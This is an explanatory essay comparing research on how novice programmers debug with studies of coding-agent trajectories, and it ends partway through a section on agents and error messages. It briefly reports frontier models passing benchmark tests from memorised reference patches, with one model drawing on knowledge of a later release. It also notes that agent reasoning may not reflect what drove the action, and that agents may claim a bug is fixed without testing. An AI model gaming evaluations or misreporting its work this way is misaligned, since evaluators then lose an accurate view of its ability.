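# Novice debugging studies and the failures of coding agents

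## Debugging, coding agents and the records each leaves

Debugging means finding out why a computer program goes wrong and fixing it. Professional programmers spend a good part of their time on it, and beginners often find it the most discouraging part of learning to program. Since the 1980s, education researchers have recorded the debugging of novices, people in roughly their first year of programming. Since 2025, software researchers have been collecting comparable records of coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands in a loop until they end it themselves. Some of the agents' behaviour seems to resemble that of novices, such as making edits with no visible reason. How far the resemblance can be established depends partly on what each kind of record contains.

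### How debugging works

Debugging starts when somebody notices a failure, meaning that the program stops with an error message or runs and produces the wrong output. The debugger has to understand what the program should have done to have something to compare the output with. The debugger then forms a hypothesis, a belief about the cause that is specific enough to predict what a test or an edit will show. The hypothesis guides the search for the fault, the place in the code that has to change. After changing the code, the debugger runs the program again to see whether the prediction held. If it did not, the cycle starts over.

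In *An Investigation Into Secondary School Students' Debugging Behaviour in Python*, Gale and Sentance (2025) say that beginners should ideally follow nearly the same sequence. Alaboudi and LaToza (2021) report in *An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes* that professionals work in a similar way. The professionals guess at a cause from past experience and clues in the program's behaviour, then test the guess by editing the code or inspecting its values as it runs. Some follow the execution forwards from the start and others work backwards from the wrong output, so they often locate the fault and form the hypothesis at the same time.

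Errors come in three main types:

- A syntax error breaks the grammar of the programming language, and the program does not start.
- A runtime error occurs in a grammatical program that reaches an instruction it cannot carry out. The program stops at that point with a message.
- A logical error lets the program run to the end and do the wrong thing. There is no message.

Gale and Sentance put type errors, such as comparing text with a number, in a separate category, although in Python these are also runtime errors.

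One of their classroom exercises is small enough to work through completely. The program should print the volume of a box 25 cm high, 50 cm wide and 25 cm deep. As the pupils received it, the last line lacked a quotation mark. Python checks the grammar of a whole file before running any of it, so the first message concerned line 6 and gave no hint of a different fault higher up. With the quotation mark in place, the program looks like this:

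| Line | Code | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `# Question 1` | A comment, which Python ignores |
| 2 | `height = depth` | Gives the height the same value as the depth |
| 3 | `width = 50` | Sets the width in centimetres |
| 4 | `depth = 25` | Sets the depth in centimetres |
| 5 | `volume = height * width * depth` | Multiplies the three measurements |
| 6 | `print("The volume is", volume)` | Shows the answer on the screen |

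Python now stops at line 2 and reports that the name "depth" is not defined, although line 4 defines it. A good debugger treats this apparent contradiction as a clue. If "depth" had no value when Python reached line 2, then Python must run the lines in order from the top, and line 4 comes too late. If someone had instead misspelt the name, the word on line 2 would differ from the word on line 4 by a letter or a capital. The words match, so reading the program is enough to rule out that explanation.

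If the order of the lines is the cause, moving `depth = 25` above `height = depth` should remove the error, and the program should print 31,250 (25 × 50 × 25). Reversing line 2 to `depth = height` should not help, because Python would then report that `height` is not defined. The debugger moves the line, runs the program and sees 31,250.

Replacing line 2 with `height = 25` also removes the error and prints 31,250, but it is a poorer repair. Gale and Sentance call this kind of repair hard-coded, meaning that it satisfies the exercise as described but fails with other values. Changing the depth to 30 shows the difference. The reordered program prints 45,000, because its height still depends on the depth, while the hard-coded one prints 37,500. The original line 2 suggests that the height was meant to depend on the depth, so 45,000 is right.

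The same exercise can also produce a logical error. If a pupil puts the missing quotation mark at the end of the last line, after `volume`, the syntax is valid, but the finished program prints the word "volume" where the number should be.

In the box program, the symptom is the message about line 2 and the cause is the order of the lines. The two are further apart in another exercise from the same set, where line 2 stores the number 1 as text but no error appears until line 4 compares that text with the number 12. The error message gives line 4, although the mistake is on line 2. In professional software, the gap may span many files or hours of running time. Alaboudi and LaToza cite an analysis of programmers' "war stories" in which the two most common reasons a bug was hard were such gaps and debugging tools that did not apply.

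### What a coding agent is

A coding agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and a scaffold, an ordinary program around the model that supplies tools, instructions and a record of past steps. At each turn, the scaffold sends the model the task and the record so far. The model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running a test, often after some reasoning. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the record for the next turn.

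Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds for *Inside the Scaffold* and found that seven used this loop as their main structure. The others ranged from fixed pipelines to searches over many candidate repairs. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same loop in two widely used tools, Codex CLI and OpenCode, where the model chooses the next tool on every pass. In such agents, the model therefore chooses what to suspect and what to try, but the scaffold limits what it can do and see. Rombaut counted seven strategies for shortening a record that has grown too long, and an agent may lose an earlier finding because the scaffold removed it.

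A trajectory is the step-by-step record of one run, including the agent's actions and the environment's responses. A patch is the set of code changes the agent has made or submits. Researchers often compare it with the reference patch, which is the fix the project's developers made. Hidden tests decide whether the agent's patch is correct, so it can pass even if it looks quite unlike the reference patch. The agent sees neither the tests nor the reference patch.

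Much of the research on agents uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, the agent receives the text of the report and the project's code. Its patch must pass hidden tests that failed before the developers' fix, and other tests that check whether the patch broke anything else.

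Neither a pass nor a fail on this benchmark reliably measures debugging ability. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Many of the tests rejected working repairs. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce reference patches or details of task descriptions from memory. An agent that remembers a fix can pass without forming a hypothesis about the bug. On one task, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description did not specify, which the model knew from information about a later release. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

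Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work at the command line, including compiling software, configuring systems and training models. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task consists of an instruction, an isolated computing environment, a set of tests and a worked solution, and only the final state of the environment is scored. The benchmark's maintainers revise it continually, so a score means little without the version. In the Terminal-Bench 3.0 results, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed 33.8% of attempts, compared with 83.8% on version 2.1. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, and Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* dates it to August 2026.

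The relative importance of the model and the scaffold has changed over time, so researchers disagree about it less than one might expect. In 2024 OpenAI noted that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of a smaller SWE-bench set with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, using 14 models including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4. Agents with the same model succeeded and failed on the same tasks far more often than agents with the same scaffold, and the differences between scaffolds shrank as models improved.

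One example is a bug in the Django web framework that needed a one-line fix. Two agents with the same scaffold took almost the same number of actions, so counting steps would not show how differently they worked. The agent with Claude 4 Sonnet reproduced the bug, made a single edit and checked it several times. The agent with GPT-4 found the right file, but its repeated edits produced 28 syntax errors and it never ran the project's tests.

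### What the records show about intention

Most classroom evidence comes from program snapshots. Gale and Sentance's editor saved a copy of the program each time a pupil pressed run, along with the time and any error message. Suppose two pupils both move `depth = 25` to the top of the box program, one because she understands that Python runs from top to bottom and the other by guesswork. If the second pupil tried other arrangements without running them, the two sets of snapshots would be identical. Gale and Sentance therefore analyse only how pupils changed their programs, not why. They also surveyed pupils about the techniques they had used, but the answers were too short and vague to match reliably with the logs.

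Keystroke logs show pauses and the edits between runs, but they are laborious to interpret. The same editor recorded keystrokes, but Gale and Sentance judged them too fine-grained to analyse across 322 attempts. Even a complete log doesn't show the reason for what it records, since a minute's pause before an edit may be careful thought or a conversation with a neighbour.

In a think-aloud session, participants describe what they are thinking as they work. Whalley, Settle and Luxton-Reilly published such a study of novices in 2023. Alaboudi and LaToza used a similar method with professionals, studying 30 hours of live-streamed programming in which 11 developers explained their work to viewers. They chose live streams because logs made it hard to tell what a developer intended, or even whether an action was part of debugging. Such studies are much smaller than log studies, one of which, cited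 by Alaboudi and LaToza, covered 18,000 hours. People can also report only what they notice and can put into words, which is particularly difficult for novices, and having to explain each step may make people more careful than usual.

A trajectory records behaviour more completely than any of these. It keeps edits that the agent later undid, and it shows which files the agent opened, because an agent has to request a file before it can read it. A snapshot doesn't show that a pupil read a line of code and thought about it.

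Even a complete record has to be interpreted. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 Terminal-Bench trajectories from seven 2025 models, and note that the raw logs do not show where a chain of errors began or what caused it. They had Claude Opus 4.6 draft the labels, and two people then checked each failed run. The checkers' agreement ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gale and Sentance reached 0.64 with their snapshots. The gap probably overstates how much easier trajectories are to read than snapshots, because both of Zhao and colleagues' checkers started from the same draft labels.

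Trajectories may also contain text in which the model explains itself, which resembles a large-scale think-aloud study, but this text is often missing or brief. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 sessions from real developers' work, most of them with Claude Code. Only 11.5% contained any separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests it was a summary. The agent's closing report referred to about one action in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich distinguish the log of actions, which the scaffold records, from the plan and the report, which the model writes, so the log can be used to check both.

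Even full reasoning does not prove what drove an action, because the model generates its explanation the same way it generates everything else and may have settled on a choice before writing the words that justify it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested this with a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, navigating a grid with a key and a locked door. They interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. The preferred move typically settled about halfway through the text. In the 753 decisions where the text stated a choice, the preference had nearly always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens (words or fragments of words). In three failures they examined closely, the model chose to move in a blocked direction even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the direction was blocked.

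However, the reasoning text can affect what the model does. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the model's forced choice followed the transplanted reasoning. A maze is very different from a software project, and the result may not carry over in detail to larger models.

For coding agents, Rombaut cites a 2025 study by Bouzenia and Pradel in which thought and action disagreed in only 0.5 to 4.8% of steps, though these steps were strongly associated with failure. The low rate is only weak evidence that the stated thought guided the action, since an explanation composed after the choice would also agree with it. The rate also depends on how it is measured. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), two ways of extracting an agent's stated decision from its text gave mismatch rates that differed by a factor of about ten. The agents in that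 study generally did what they said they would do, but went wrong earlier by drawing conclusions that their own reasoning did not support.

Behaviour after the explanation is therefore better evidence of a hypothesis than the explanation alone. If an agent working on the box program writes that "depth" has no value yet on line 2, a researcher can check whether it moves the line, whether it runs the program and what it does if the result is not 31,250. A researcher can also do something with agents that is impossible in a classroom, which is to restart a run many times from the same step with one sentence of the reasoning changed and see whether the next edit changes too.

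## What education studies found about novices, and what they predict

Education researchers have offered several explanations for why beginners debug badly, which lead to different expectations about agents. If beginners guess because they do not know the programming language, an agent that knows it well should have little reason to guess. But if they guess because they have never learned to test one idea at a time, an agent could guess too, even though it knows far more than they do.

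### Stoppers, movers and tinkerers

Much of the vocabulary dates from 1986, when Perkins and colleagues described how schoolchildren behaved when their LOGO and BASIC programs went wrong. In Gale and Sentance's summary of the study, "stoppers" gave up when they met a difficulty, while "movers" kept changing and running the program and never paused long enough to look stuck. Some movers, the "extreme movers", worked too fast for their changes to be deliberate. Others, the "tinkerers", made one small change after another in the hope that the program would start to work.

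In the box program, a stopper would give up at the message about line 2, `height = depth`. A tinkerer might put quotation marks around `depth`. The message disappears because `"depth"` is now text rather than a name. But multiplying text by a whole number in Python repeats it, so the program runs to the end and prints "depth" 1,250 times instead of the volume. A tinkerer who sees this and undoes the change has lost a few seconds and learned something about quotation marks, but one who leaves the marks in and starts altering line 5 has added a second fault.

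Researchers therefore don't treat all tinkering as bad. Perkins and colleagues thought it could be a useful strategy, and Gale and Sentance object mainly to unsystematic tinkering, because the errors pile up. They also cite a study by Jemmali and colleagues in which the more successful students made small, targeted changes. So the small size of a change is poor evidence that it was random, meaning made without a hypothesis about why it should work.

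### Fragile knowledge

Perkins and Martin proposed an explanation for much of this behaviour. They called beginners' knowledge of programming fragile, meaning "partial, hard to access, and often misused". Gale and Sentance list four forms of it, which the box program can illustrate:

- Partial knowledge is an incomplete understanding of a concept. The pupil has not grasped that Python runs the lines from top to bottom, so line 4 seems to define "depth" perfectly well.
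- Inert knowledge is something the pupil knows but does not recall when it is needed. The pupil could state the rule about the order of lines, but does not think of it when the message appears.
- Misplaced knowledge comes to mind at the wrong time. The pupil remembers that Python has a double equals sign, which compares two values, and puts it on line 2, where the program has to store a value.
- Conglomerated knowledge is a faulty combination of several elements. The pupil writes `height = depth and depth = 25`, which gives Python all the necessary information in a form it does not accept.

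A teacher could not tell from a log whether a pupil's knowledge was partial or inert, but could find out by asking the pupil in what order Python runs the lines.

Tinkering makes sense for a pupil with fragile knowledge, who may half remember the correct form of a statement and find it by trying variants. Gale and Sentance describe tinkering and extreme moving as ways to try many possible fixes quickly, and say that students who don't know how to resolve an error may feel they have little choice. If fragile knowledge is the main cause, guessing should decline as pupils learn more, because a pupil who knows the correct form can write it the first time. Fragile knowledge also explains why beginners can fix some errors but can't do so consistently.

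### Finding a bug and fixing it

In 1986, Gugerty and Olson gave novices and skilled programmers the same faulty programs, first in LOGO and then in Pascal. The skilled programmers were faster and more often right, largely because they formed better hypotheses about the bug after studying less of the code. The novices often added new bugs while they looked for the original one.

Katz and Anderson studied students who knew LISP reasonably well, so most of their errors were slips. The students had more trouble finding a faulty line than repairing it, which they could usually do once they had found it. How they searched affected which lines they looked at, but made little difference to how well they judged each one. According to Whalley, Settle and Luxton-Reilly, in *A Think-aloud Study of Novice Debugging*, Katz and Anderson found the search particularly difficult for students working on other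 people's programs. This is relevant to agents, which often start with a project they did not write.

Two decades later, Fitzgerald, Lewandowski and colleagues (2008), in *Debugging*, adapted Katz and Anderson's study for Java. They interviewed 21 students at seven colleges and universities while the students worked. All were in a second programming course, so they were relatively advanced novices. Each wrote a program for a typical introductory problem and then debugged a version with valid syntax and several logical errors. The students found 70% of the bugs and fixed 97% of those, or about 68% of the total. More than nine in ten of the bugs they left unrepaired were ones they had not found.

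The 97% may slightly overstate the students' skill at fixing bugs, since a successful fix is also the clearest sign that a student has found one. But Fitzgerald, McCauley and colleagues report in *Debugging From the Student Perspective* (2010) that students themselves considered finding bugs harder than fixing them. The 2008 results also show that debugging is partly a separate skill from programming. Most of the good debuggers were good programmers for their level, but some good programmers debugged poorly.

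A companion paper by Zander, Simon and colleagues (2008), also called *Debugging*, looks at the 21 students' methods. Many found and fixed bugs sensibly, by tracing the code by hand, switching off parts of it, printing intermediate values or testing methodically. Some spotted errors because a piece of code "just didn't look right". Others had few methods or applied them badly, and sometimes introduced new bugs. Whalley and colleagues describe a student who misused a standard diagnostic technique by putting the same print statement in both branches of a condition. The same word would appear whichever branch the program took, so the test could not reveal anything about the condition.

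In *Analysis of a Process for Introductory Debugging* (2021), Whalley, Settle and Luxton-Reilly set paper exercises that asked students to reason from the symptoms of a bug to its cause. Most could infer the likely problem from a single failing test, but far fewer could say where it was or how to fix it. They could not run the program to check, which probably made the task harder than Fitzgerald and colleagues' exercise. Still, the result suggests how a novice might abandon a correct hypothesis. A student who rightly suspects that a loop stops too early but changes the wrong line will see no improvement and may conclude that the suspicion was wrong.

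### Whether novices lack knowledge or method

Researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether beginners mainly lack knowledge or a method for using it. Wescourt and Hemphill (1978), in *Representing and Teaching Knowledge for Troubleshooting/Debugging*, examined many records from programming students and a smaller amount of data on experienced and inexperienced debuggers. They thought the evidence fitted the view that experts have specific knowledge gained through experience, some of it idiosyncratic, but not necessarily better general strategies.

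Wescourt and Hemphill also saw flaws in how some beginners debugged. These students missed bugs because they tested too little, and they did not use a bug's visible effects to narrow down its cause. They were quick to attempt minor and sometimes irrational repairs, and they were poor at backtracking after a repair failed. Later researchers reported much of the same behavior, but Wescourt and Hemphill called their own conclusions informal because their attempt at a more rigorous analysis of the students' strategies had failed.

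The case for method rests partly on how experts behave when their knowledge is of little help. In *Learning and Teaching Programming*, a review of the field, Robins, Rountree and Rountree (2003) describe an experiment by Widowski and Eyferth in which people read conventionally and unusually structured programs one line at a time. Experts read long stretches of the conventional programs and short, frequent stretches of the unusual ones, while novices read both in the same way. The experts noticed that they could not rely on familiar patterns in the unusual programs and changed how they worked. Robins and colleagues also list a willingness to abandon questionable hypotheses as a characteristic of experts.

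White's *Teaching novices to debug* also stresses method. First-year university students were weaker than experts in every respect, but White considered their lack of strategy critical. They used test cases poorly and did not keep track of their progress. A student who loses track can easily try the same repair twice or forget which change helped.

Few students seem to form and test hypotheses when they debug. *Novice Reflections on Debugging* (Whalley, Settle and Luxton-Reilly, 2021) examined what students believed about their own debugging. Few described anything like the scientific method that many software developers follow informally. Some were content with their improvised approaches, and others wanted to become more thorough. Most did not apply the structured process they had learned in class, even though they were struggling. Their descriptions were vague, so the results may understate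 how often they tested an idea without thinking of it as a hypothesis.

The later think-aloud study gives a closer look at three first-year Python students who had learned a debugging process several weeks before. Their tasks ranged from a loop that ran one time too many or too few to a program with several functions and several bugs, and they received test cases that exposed the faults. Whalley and colleagues found that understanding the program and gathering evidence helped the students, while imprecision and failure to follow an idea through hindered them. They also review earlier work in which successful students considered a range of possible causes, while others pursued only one or two. With only three participants, the study cannot establish how common these behaviors are.

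Knowledge and method are hard to separate because each can hide a lack of the other. Someone who recognises a bug at once needs no method. Working systematically won't teach someone a rule they have never heard of unless an experiment happens to reveal it. The most direct test is to teach method alone and see whether students then repair more bugs. Comparing beginners with experts can't separate the two, because experts have more of both.

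### A classroom study of 73 pupils

Gale and Sentance's study is the most useful of these for a comparison with agents, because they recorded many debugging attempts and examined them run by run. They also studied school pupils using a text-based language, a group that other researchers have mostly neglected. Spörer and Michaeli (2025), in *Investigating Debugging Processes*, found 36 studies of how students debug, and Gale and Sentance counted only six that focused on this group.

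The participants were 73 pupils aged 12 to 14, from three classes at two English schools. They had been learning Python at school for no more than a year, after several years of building programs from ready-made blocks in other languages. Their teachers ran the study in an ordinary lesson, told them to work alone and gave them about half an hour for five exercises. Each exercise included a short faulty program, a description of what it should do and the number of errors it contained. The editor showed error messages but did not show how many errors remained, so pupils had to judge when a program was right.

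| Exercise | Errors at the start | Attempts | Attempts ending in a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 syntax, 1 runtime | 72 | 34 (47%) |
| 2 | 2 syntax, 1 logical | 71 | 36 (51%) |
| 3 | 1 syntax, 3 logical | 68 | 25 (37%) |
| 4 | 1 runtime, 1 type, 2 logical | 60 | 23 (38%) |
| 5 | 1 syntax, 3 logical | 51 | 24 (47%) |
| All | | 322 | 142 (44%) |

The median attempt lasted about four and a half minutes. Eight pupils corrected every program they attempted, while 26 corrected none. Pupils did slightly better on the last exercise, but this may reflect who reached it, since it had 21 fewer attempts than the first.

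The overall figure of 44% measures something different from Fitzgerald and colleagues' 68%, because Gale and Sentance counted a program as correct only if no error remained. A pupil with an 80% chance of fixing each error would fully repair a program with four errors only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Nine in ten pupils resolved at least one of the original errors, so most could debug to some extent but had difficulty doing it reliably.

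Gale replayed all 322 attempts and developed categories for the changes pupils made between runs. Sentance then coded 45 of the attempts with the same categories, and they describe their agreement of 0.64 as moderate. They recorded only whether a behaviour occurred in an attempt, so a pupil who undid one change counted the same as a pupil who undid ten. Their percentages are therefore not directly comparable with the rates per step that some agent researchers report. They also did not credit pupils for fixing errors the pupils had introduced themselves, which makes the debugging look somewhat worse than it was.

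Gale and Sentance propose four barriers that kept pupils from debugging reliably. The first is fragile knowledge. Pupils often edited the right line and still failed to repair it. In exercise 3, a condition contained a single equals sign where Python requires a double one. A pupil they call Leandro went to the line named in the error message and added a colon straight after `if`. The line needed a colon only at the end, where it already had one. He seems to have remembered that the line needs a colon but put it in the wrong place. With the extra colon there, Python would have kept showing the same message even if he had then corrected the equals sign.

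The second barrier is that pupils did not debug systematically or reflect enough. They often made changes so early that they could not have read the program properly, let alone formed a hypothesis about it. Gale and Sentance do not determine why. The pupils may not have known a systematic method, may not have been taught one, or may have preferred not to use one. An early edit is also reasonable when the first error is a missing quotation mark, and some pupils may have fixed such errors before studying the rest of the program.

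The third is the syntax barrier. A pupil who cannot fix the syntax never finds out whether the logic is right. Many of the pupils' programs had syntax errors for long periods, and pupils often introduced more while trying to fix something else.

The fourth barrier is emotions and attitudes. Struggling with errors can discourage pupils, who may then give up or make careless changes that cause more errors. Gale and Sentance have the least direct evidence for this barrier. They surveyed the pupils' feelings after the exercises, but their categories for individual changes were too detailed to match with the survey answers.

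All four barriers are interpretations. Leandro's colon, for example, could reflect fragile knowledge, haste or both. The exercises may have been too hard, but Gale and Sentance think they were not, because the teachers had approved the level, the pupils' ratings of their own performance were spread evenly around the middle, and nearly every pupil fixed something. The schools had above-average achievement, so the results probably do not exaggerate the difficulties of pupils in general.

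### What an agent could share with a novice

The syntax barrier is the easiest of the four to set aside because current models write valid Python with little trouble. The agent that kept breaking the syntax on the Django bug ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023.

An agent's knowledge may be fragile in some of the ways a pupil's is. An agent knows far more of a programming language than a pupil does, but its knowledge of a particular project may be just as partial, because it depends on which files the agent has opened. An agent may also have something like inert knowledge. The model in Okcu and colleagues' maze seemed to show this when it chose a direction that it could correctly identify as blocked.

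The finding that novices debug unsystematically could apply to agents almost unchanged. Neither the basic agent loop nor Gale and Sentance's editor requires a hypothesis before an edit, and both agents and pupils can try a change with little effort. Emotions are much harder to compare. A trajectory would not establish that an agent was discouraged, and an agent may stop early for other reasons, such as a limit on its number of steps.

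Some signs that researchers use with pupils do not work for agents. A pupil who edits and runs a program twice in five seconds has probably not thought about it, but a model can produce a page of reasoning in that time. The agent's actions between two edits are more informative. If it reads a relevant function or runs a test that could distinguish two possible causes, the next edit is less likely to be random.

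Even a close resemblance between the behaviour of novices and agents is weak evidence of a shared cause. The evidence would be stronger if removing the supposed cause made the behaviour rarer. For example, if agents make random edits because they know too little about a project, they should make fewer after reading the relevant files. If they lack a systematic method, they may keep guessing even after reading them. The table applies this reasoning to five patterns.

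| Pattern | Cause proposed in novices | Could an agent share it? | What trajectories should show if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread error messages | Fragile knowledge of the language, made worse by messages that are vague or name the wrong line | Fragile knowledge of common messages is unlikely. A misleading message could deceive an agent too. | With fragile knowledge, the agent misreads even clear, common messages. If only misleading messages are to blame, it goes wrong mainly where the message points away from the fault. |
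| Random edits | Too little knowledge to work out the repair, or no habit of forming a hypothesis first | Yes, for unfamiliar projects and for method. Ignorance of basic syntax is unlikely. | The agent makes several edits in a row without reading code or running a test that could separate the possible causes. If knowledge is the problem, this becomes rarer once it has read the relevant code. |
| Abandoned correct hypotheses | Poor tracking of what has helped, and difficulty telling a wrong idea from a right idea applied in the wrong place | Yes. A scaffold may also remove an earlier finding from the record. | The agent drops a correct diagnosis after one faulty repair, or undoes a correct edit when an unrelated test fails. If lost findings are the cause, this happens more often after the scaffold shortens the record. |
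| Persistence in wrong hypotheses | Considering only one or two causes, and making little use of evidence against them | Yes. The agent's earlier reasoning usually stays in the record and can influence later choices. | The agent keeps editing the same place after a test has contradicted its explanation. It changes course more often if researchers restart the run without the early diagnosis. |
| False belief that the bug is fixed | Too little testing, and treating a program that runs as a program that is right | Yes. The agent often chooses its own checks and cannot see the hidden tests. | The agent reports success after running no test, or after a test that would have passed with the bug still there. |

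## Misreading error messages

A programmer who makes poor use of an error message may have not read it, misunderstood it, trusted it when it named the wrong place, or understood it and done nothing about it. Exercise 4 in Gale and Sentance's study can illustrate all four. Line 2 stores a number as text in `count`, which causes an error when line 4 checks whether `count` is less than 12. Python reports that it does not support `<` between "str" (text) and "int" (a whole number).

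- A pupil who does not read the message notices only that the program has stopped, and changes something or presses run again.
- A pupil who misunderstands it might think that Python has no `<` sign and try another symbol.
- A pupil who trusts the line number might put quotation marks around the 12 on line 4. Python can compare two pieces of text, so the message goes away, but the program then stops at line 6, where it has to add 1 to `count`.
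- A pupil who understands the message but does not act on it might realise that `count` holds text, go off to correct a misspelt name on line 7 and never come back.

These pupils' edits often look the same in a log, although the pupils need different help. A plainer message might help the one who thinks `<` is missing from Python, but it won't help the one who never looks at it.

### Reading and understanding

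In Gale and Sentance's study, 97% of pupils at least once made their first change on the line given in the error message, and this happened in 80% of all attempts. The pupils evidently used the messages, though perhaps only for the line number. The editor's message for a syntax error was typically just "bad input" and a line number, so there was often little else to use. Three-quarters of the pupils also reran a faulty program without changing it, with a median gap of 0.37 seconds between runs. That is too short to read a message, but some of them may have been clicking the button impatiently.

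Eye tracking gives more direct evidence. In *Do Developers Read Compiler Error Messages?*, Barik, Smith and colleagues (2017) recorded where 56 students looked while trying to fix ten faults in a Java library. The students were taking software engineering courses and had an average of 1.4 years' professional experience, so they were not beginners. Depending on the task, 13% to 25% of their fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) fell on error messages, which is a lot for a sentence or two of text.

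In an eye-tracking study by Barik and colleagues, the average fixation on an error message lasted 419 milliseconds, compared with 394 for code and, in earlier research, 275 for ordinary English prose. Longer fixations generally mean harder text, so they conclude that developers read error messages and find them about as difficult as code. Students who kept returning to a message were less likely to fix the fault, but rereading accounted for only a small part of the differences in success.

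Beginners may read an error message without knowing what its words mean. In *Mind Your Language*, Marceau, Fisler and Krishnamurthi (2011) studied students using DrRacket, a teaching environment whose messages they and its other developers had refined over many years. One student spent two and a half minutes on a message about a "function body" without making progress. When asked what the phrase meant, the student guessed that it was the function's input. The interviewer pointed to the body of a different function, and the student then fixed the error.

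Marceau and colleagues followed this up with a quiz at three universities, in which students had to find examples of technical terms in a short program. The 15 terms came from the messages students saw most often, and the students had used DrRacket for at least a couple of months. Only four of the terms were matched to a correct example by more than half the students. Hearing a term in class raised scores for it by about 14 percentage points.

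Students also had trouble with the grammar of the messages. Many messages had the form "expected X but found Y", where X is something the program lacks. In a second quiz, Marceau and colleagues asked students which piece of code certain words in the "expected" half referred to. Students correctly answered 46% of the time that the words referred to no code in the program. Another student, whose program lacked a closing bracket, added the word `name` to the program, perhaps because the message listed a name as what DrRacket expected.

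### Messages that point to the wrong place

A compiler often describes an error based on where it detected the problem, which may be some distance from the mistake. McCall (2016), in *Novice Programmer Errors*, gives this as one reason error messages are inaccurate, and adds that logically different mistakes can produce the same message.

In 31 of the 60 attempts at exercise 4 (52%), pupils ran the program and then made changes to line 4 that fixed nothing. Line 4 contained a separate logical error, so checking it was reasonable, but the cause of the error message was on line 2. A pupil whom Gale and Sentance call Kai spent almost two and a half minutes on three early changes that had no effect, including putting brackets around `count` on line 4.

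The message contained enough information to find the fault. Since 12 is a number, `count` must be the text, and the next step is to look for the line that sets `count`. But a pupil can reason this way only if they know what "str" and "int" mean. The 52% therefore probably includes both pupils who trusted the line number and pupils who couldn't use anything else in the message.

Error messages also led Barik and colleagues' more experienced students to make fixes in the wrong place. In one task, the researchers had deleted a method that two other classes inherited from a parent class. Eclipse, the students' programming environment, displayed two messages, one for each inheriting class, stating that it must implement the method. 91% of the students did so, adding the method twice instead of restoring it once in the parent. In another task, a method name was misspelt as `sublist` instead of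 `subList`, and 85% submitted a wrong repair. Many removed the annotation that made the compiler check the name, which got rid of the message but left the misspelling.

Across the ten tasks, wrong repairs took an average of 20 seconds longer than correct ones, so carelessness does not explain these results well. Neither does inexperience, at least the kind found in a first-year class. Most of these students followed a misleading message, so an agent that does the same gives poor evidence, from that mistake alone, that it debugs like a novice.

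DrRacket also highlights part of the program, and several of the students Marceau and colleagues interviewed had at first taken the highlight to mean "edit here". The researchers found that the highlights had five different meanings, and "edit here" fitted at most two of them. If a program defines a function with five inputs and calls it with four, DrRacket highlights the call, although the mistake may be in the definition. The best student they interviewed had learned to read the error message in such cases and compare the call with the definition.

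### Whether better messages help

If poor messages were the main problem, rewriting them should help beginners fix more errors. Researchers have studied the question for over half a century. *Programming Error Messages* (Becker, Denny and colleagues, 2019) collects more than 300 references and offers guidelines, noting whether the support for each is historical, anecdotal or empirical. The guidelines include making messages more readable, giving context and showing solutions or hints (summarised in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Compiler Error Messages Considered Unhelpful*, 2021).

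Marceau and colleagues think an error message should not propose a solution, because students tend to treat DrRacket as an oracle and a wrong suggestion would mislead them, although the students they interviewed wanted suggestions. A deleted method in Barik and colleagues' study shows the danger. It produced an error message that amounted to a suggested repair, and nearly everyone adopted the repair.

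Experiments with enhanced error messages have given mixed results. Prather, Pettit and colleagues (2017) compared three studies, one of which found a benefit while the other two found no conclusive evidence of one. They suggested several explanations, including that students do not read the messages and that researchers are measuring the wrong thing.

In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) gave each of 103 people recruited online one of four faulty Python programs. Some saw Python's own error message, while others saw a version rewritten by a language model, either as a short practical hint or as a longer explanation. Each person had three attempts to fix the program, and hidden tests checked the repair. People found the short hints clearer and less demanding than Python's messages, but the differences in how many people fixed the program were not statistically significant.

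| Message | Lower-scoring group (38 people) | Higher-scoring group (65 people) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python's own | 46% | 68% | 60% |
| Short practical hint | 54% | 82% | 71% |
| Longer explanation | 42% | 90% | 73% |

Participants were grouped by a short Python test and years of experience, so the lower-scoring ones were not necessarily first-year novices. Only 12 or 13 of them saw each message type, so one person shifts the result by about eight points, and a real benefit of ten points could easily have gone undetected. Moraru and colleagues also cite a larger randomised study in which messages written by a GPT model reduced repeated runs and extra attempts.

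In one of the four programs, Python's message pointed to the wrong line, while the rewritten messages pointed to the right one. In the higher-scoring group, 2 of 6 people fixed the error with Python's message and 9 of 11 with a rewritten one. In the lower-scoring group, the figures were 1 of 3 and 2 of 6. These numbers are tiny, but the results suggest that correcting the location may matter more than improving the wording, and that people need some knowledge to benefit from the correction.

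### How often agents misread output

An agent is unlikely to miss an error message the way a pupil can, because the scaffold normally includes each command's output in the model's input. The exceptions are commands that discard their output and scaffolds that truncate it. But finding a message in the input does not show that the model used it.

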